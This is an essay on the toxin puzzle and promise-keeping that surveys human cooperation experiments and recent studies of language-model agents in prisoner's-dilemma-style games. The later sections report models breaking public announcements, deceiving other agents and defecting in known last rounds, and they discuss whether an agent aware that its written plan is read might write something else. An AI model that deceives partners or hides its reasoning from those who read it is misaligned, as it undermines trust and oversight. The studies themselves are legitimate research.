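People cannot hand each other a program that settles what they will do, so the neighbour has to judge from a conversation whether the farmer intends to return his help. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the intention benefits her only if he judges correctly more than two thirds of the time. Even if he could read intentions perfectly, he would do better to stay at home unless more than a third of the people who intended to return his help did so.

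### Predicting a partner's choice

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour. The students were strangers and knew they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group, so a student who planned to defect had a good reason to seem cooperative. After the conversation, each student privately chose whether to cooperate and predicted what the other two would do. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

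Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the 1993 experiment and two other replications, about 700 participants in all. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that he predicts it from a defector. Guessing gives a ratio of 1.

We can convert an odds ratio into a reading accuracy if we assume that players judge cooperators and defectors equally well. If they are right with probability *r* in both cases, the odds ratio is (*r*/(1 − *r*))², so an accuracy of two thirds corresponds to an odds ratio of 4. The last column of the table uses this conversion, which is not in the original article.

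| Study | Participants | Time to talk | Odds ratio | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes | 0.90 | 49% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes | 2.19 | 60% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 67% |
| Jeannette Brosig's 2002 study | 143 | 10 minutes | 2.58 | 62% |
| All six studies combined | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 | 60% |

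The combined accuracy is below the farmer's threshold of two thirds. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 65 percent, so even its upper end falls just short. At 60 percent, the farmer can expect 2.2 points if she intends to return the help and does, and 2.6 if she never intends to. The payoffs in the 1993 experiment were $3, $2, $1 and nothing, which would also give her a threshold of two thirds. People are translucent, as Gauthier supposed, but after half an hour together, strangers do not seem to read each other's intentions well enough for the farmer to do better by intending to return the help.

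Sparks and colleagues also found that players predicted cooperation too often, which makes things worse for an honest farmer. In general, intending to return her neighbour's help benefits her only if it makes him more than twice as likely to help her. Suppose he trusts 80 percent of the people who will return his help. With an odds ratio of 2.19, he also trusts about 65 percent of those who won't. Since 80 is less than twice 65, those who won't return his help do better than those who will.

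Percentages of correct predictions can be misleading here. In study 1, players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70 percent of the time, but so many of them cooperated that chance alone would have given 74.5 percent. In Brosig's study, acquaintances predicted each other perfectly, but there were very few of them. These results leave open how well neighbours who have known each other for years can read each other.

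The 60 percent figure may also be too low, for two reasons. The researchers left out players who openly promised to defect, and partners always predicted those players correctly. The one study that found no accuracy also had the largest groups, so a private conversation between two farmers might reveal more.

All of these studies measured how well people predict *choices* rather than intentions. Predicting choices is more useful to the neighbour. But a player can predict correctly by noticing that his partner is kind, and a kind partner may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting him. She then has an ordinary reason to cooperate, so the toxin argument doesn't apply to her.

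### Why people keep promises

In a trust game, one player decides whether to rely on another, who then decides whether to reward that trust. This is close to the harvest case. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let the players communicate, and recorded their promises, their lies and their beliefs about each other. Promises went with more trustworthy behaviour. Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt aversion, meaning that a promise leads the first player to expect cooperation, and the second then cooperates to avoid letting him down.

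*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the experiment under a double-blind procedure gave results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. The procedure was designed to remove any pressure on players to keep their promises because the experimenters were watching.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, tested the guilt explanation against the possibility that people want to keep their word. He found that changes in what players thought others expected of them could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people seem to prefer keeping a promise for its own sake.

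Either explanation gives the farmer an ordinary reason to help, so she can make the promise sincerely. If guilt would bother her more than losing 2 points, it would work like the deposit she might leave with a lawyer. If she wants to keep her word for its own sake, helping her neighbour lets her do something she values.

However, economists often use "preference" for whatever explains a person's choices. Vanberg's data may not distinguish someone who enjoys being reliable from someone who would much rather go home but helps because she thinks her promise obliges her, or from someone who follows Gauthier's test. The experiments show that promises affect what people do, but not which of these reasons they act on.

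*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied what people do after talking to a partner in a repeated dilemma. The 234 participants played against either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. Participants playing GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not chat with it, 84 percent when they had one conversation before play, and 85 percent when they had a conversation before every round. Participants almost always kept their commitments to cooperate.

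This is far above the one in three that the neighbour needs, but these participants, unlike the departing farmer, also had strong ordinary reasons to cooperate. The payoffs were 37 for exploiting a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Against a partner playing grim, a player who defected would gain 7 points at once and then lose 13 in each later round, and she could expect four more rounds.

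By contrast, when a partner defected, participants carried out their threats of punishment in only about half of the cases. This fits Gauthier's view that threats are harder to carry out rationally than assurances, but another possible explanation is that forgiving a defection can yield a higher payoff in a repeated game.

### Relying on a record

A neighbour who cannot read the farmer's face may still know how she has treated other people. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) explores this by simulating 100 players who meet at random and play prisoner's dilemmas. Before each game, the two players can publicly commit to cooperate, but the commitment counts only if both agree to it. Everyone then sees what they do. Players who cooperate after committing gain a good reputation, and those who defect after committing get a bad one. What players do without a commitment doesn't affect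 their reputation.

Krellner and Han compared nine strategies. The one they proposed commits only with trusted partners, cooperates if there is a commitment and otherwise defects. As successful strategies spread, it became very common and the population reached a high level of cooperation. A "faker" who commits and then defects can exploit others at first, but most soon refuse to commit with her.

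Observers in the simulation sometimes mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse. If they do this with probability *e*, a player who keeps her commitments has a good reputation with a fraction 1 − *e* of the others, and a faker has one with a fraction *e*. A neighbour who relied on one of these opinions would tell the two apart with an accuracy of 1 − *e*. This is above two thirds if observers make mistakes less than a third of the time, so even an unreliable record can be more useful than half an hour of conversation.

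But a record shows what someone did while she still had a reputation to protect. The farmer may have returned help for thirty years because she would need it again, and this year she won't need it again. The simulation also leaves out players who realize they no longer need a reputation, since each simulated player follows a fixed rule.

### Promises given to language models

In experiments with language models, researchers can control what a player has announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. They told each model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would really do. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6 percent of scenarios.

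This figure does not measure bad faith, because some changes of plan help everyone. In one game, a player who has announced that she will go to a bar may stay home after learning that it will be overcrowded. The game most like a prisoner's dilemma is the Diner's Dilemma, in which the players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Three diners get 3 each if they all order the cheap dish and 2 each if they all order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, each diner gains 3 by switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

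These counts, calculated from the published results, show how often each model ordered the cheap dish. Each model faced 12 scenarios in which it had supposedly announced the cheap dish and 12 in which it had supposedly announced the expensive one.

| Model | Ordered cheap after announcing cheap | Ordered cheap after announcing expensive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 0 of 12 each | 0 of 12 each |
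| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The models ordered the cheap dish 25 times out of 108 after announcing it and 27 times out of 108 after announcing the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B kept its promises to cooperate most often, but it usually ordered the cheap dish whatever it had announced. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B cooperated more often after promising to than after announcing the opposite.

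The experiment is a weak test of promise-keeping because the models had not made these promises. A person who read "You publicly announced that you would order the cheap dish" might also feel free to ignore it. The instructions also told the models to maximize their payoff, which favours the expensive dish.

When models write their own messages, the effect on cooperation depends on the model and the form of the message. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas of *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), messages in ordinary language increased cooperation between agents assigned a selfish personality. In another model, however, pairs of these agents cooperated 2 percent of the time after such messages and 53 percent of the time after exchanging one type of numerical message. GPT-4o did not show this reversal. These rates measure how often the models cooperated, not whether they kept their word.

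### Promises that models make themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play ten rounds of each game and make their own announcements. Before every round, each agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced one after another what they would do, and finally chose their actions in private.

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 percent of their announcements by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned 2 points a round. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4 percent by doing the reverse, and they earned 2.99. The rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't show whether agents cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in later rounds.

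An agent can also become honest without becoming cooperative. In a group of one Claude Opus 4.6 agent and four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced and ordered the expensive dish, so they kept every promise but still earned only 2 points each. Their ratings of trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5.

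Llama-4-Maverick tended to order the cheap dish when others said they would, and this trust lowered its score. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62 each. Toxin-style reasoning would have protected it, since an agent that expected others to defect at the last step would have ignored their announcements.

The same models behaved differently in other games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game that rewarded everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but it broke 61.9 percent of its announcements in a game where somebody had to volunteer to accept a smaller payoff. In the first game, a player who expects the others to work hard does best by working hard too. Honesty is easy there, so the farmer's neighbour can't learn much from it about what the same agent would do once its own corn was in.

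*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which agents declared what they intended to do. The declarations helped the group manage its resources, but agents also used them to mislead their neighbours. They almost never resorted to backstabbing, which the researchers considered the worst kind of lie. Lies were less effective when agents could see each other's past actions, much as in Krellner and Han's simulation.

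### A last round that the models know about

If a language model follows the reasoning behind the toxin argument, it should cooperate less when it knows there will be no later rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on many games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He told them there would be ten rounds. The players could not talk beforehand, so the results concern cooperation without promises.

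Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 56.9 percent of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9 percent and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth round, then fell to zero in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round. According to Affonso, people cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of such games.

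Gemini 3 Pro behaved as one would expect of a player who cooperates for the sake of later rounds. If it had announced in advance that it would cooperate ten times, its partner should have believed it about only nine of them. Claude Opus 4.6 more often acted as a resolute agent would, but it had given no assurance that it would cooperate, so it was not keeping one.

Smaller models may not reason about the last round at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But none of the models tested worked back from the last round (backward induction). The 32-billion-parameter model seemed instead to associate the description of the game with a general style of play.

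Researchers can also misdescribe the game that a model is playing. An earlier version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated sustained cooperation in a 15-round dilemma as a departure from backward induction. A later version corrected this, because the prompts gave the current round number but not the total. The models cooperated between 89 and 95 percent of the time through round 15, but they could not have known that it was the last round, so their cooperation could have been ordinary reciprocity.

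### Whether written reasoning foretells the choice

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If this text reliably revealed what a model was going to do, another agent could read it instead of having to prove something about the model's code.

In the ten-round experiments by Shi and colleagues, most broken promises could be predicted from the private plan. In the games with the most deception, more than 90 percent of broken announcements followed a plan to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the game about volunteering, where only 4.5 percent of its broken announcements followed such a plan.

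These figures overstate how well a plan would serve as a scan. They give the share of broken promises that followed a plan to break them, but the neighbour also needs to know how often someone who plans to keep her word does so. The experimenters showed each agent its plan again just before the final choice, so a model that tends to continue what it has already written would show the same agreement between plan and choice. The plans were private, and an agent that knew its partner would read its plan might write something else.

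Shi and colleagues got a different result in the one-shot games. They used GPT-5.1 to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale, from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic reasoning about breaking it. For most of the models, the reasoning behind most broken promises showed little or no awareness of the promise, so searching it for signs of deceit would have missed many of the defections. The results may differ because only the ten-round experiments asked the models to plan their announcements.

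Affonso found that the models' wording changed along with their behaviour. Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. But a reader who saw only the earlier rounds could easily have mistaken concern about reputation for a commitment to cooperate.

### Other explanations of a kept promise

A language model might keep a promise, and have a plan that matches it, without having an intention in Kavka's sense, one that rests on reasons for the act. Training may only have made cooperative answers more likely. Affonso found that a model's cooperation could be predicted better from who developed it than from its size, reasoning ability or generation. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose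 from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Since the payoffs were the same, such changes are unlikely to reflect a better or worse understanding of what is rational. They also suggest that these results may not hold for newer models.

A model might instead have something like a preference for honesty, which would play the same role as a person's wish to keep her word. Or it might have misunderstood the game. Affonso notes that Claude Opus models wrote about fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, and suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake. But he also allows that they may not tend to apply backward induction to these decisions.

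A better test would use the harvest case. The second player would promise to help, receive help, and then choose whether to help in return, with no further rounds and nobody watching. She would also have to show she understood that refusing would leave her better off. If she helped anyway, she would have kept her promise under the conditions the toxin argument describes. The experimenter could vary whether she made the promise, to check whether it affected her choice.

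A defender of the toxin argument could still say that she was irrational, or that the stated payoffs left out her concern for fairness or for keeping her word. Her behaviour cannot refute the second reply, because a preference for helping can explain any choice to help. The neighbour can learn from experiments how often people like her keep their promises, but not whether she would have had sufficient reason to keep this one if she had cared only about her harvest.
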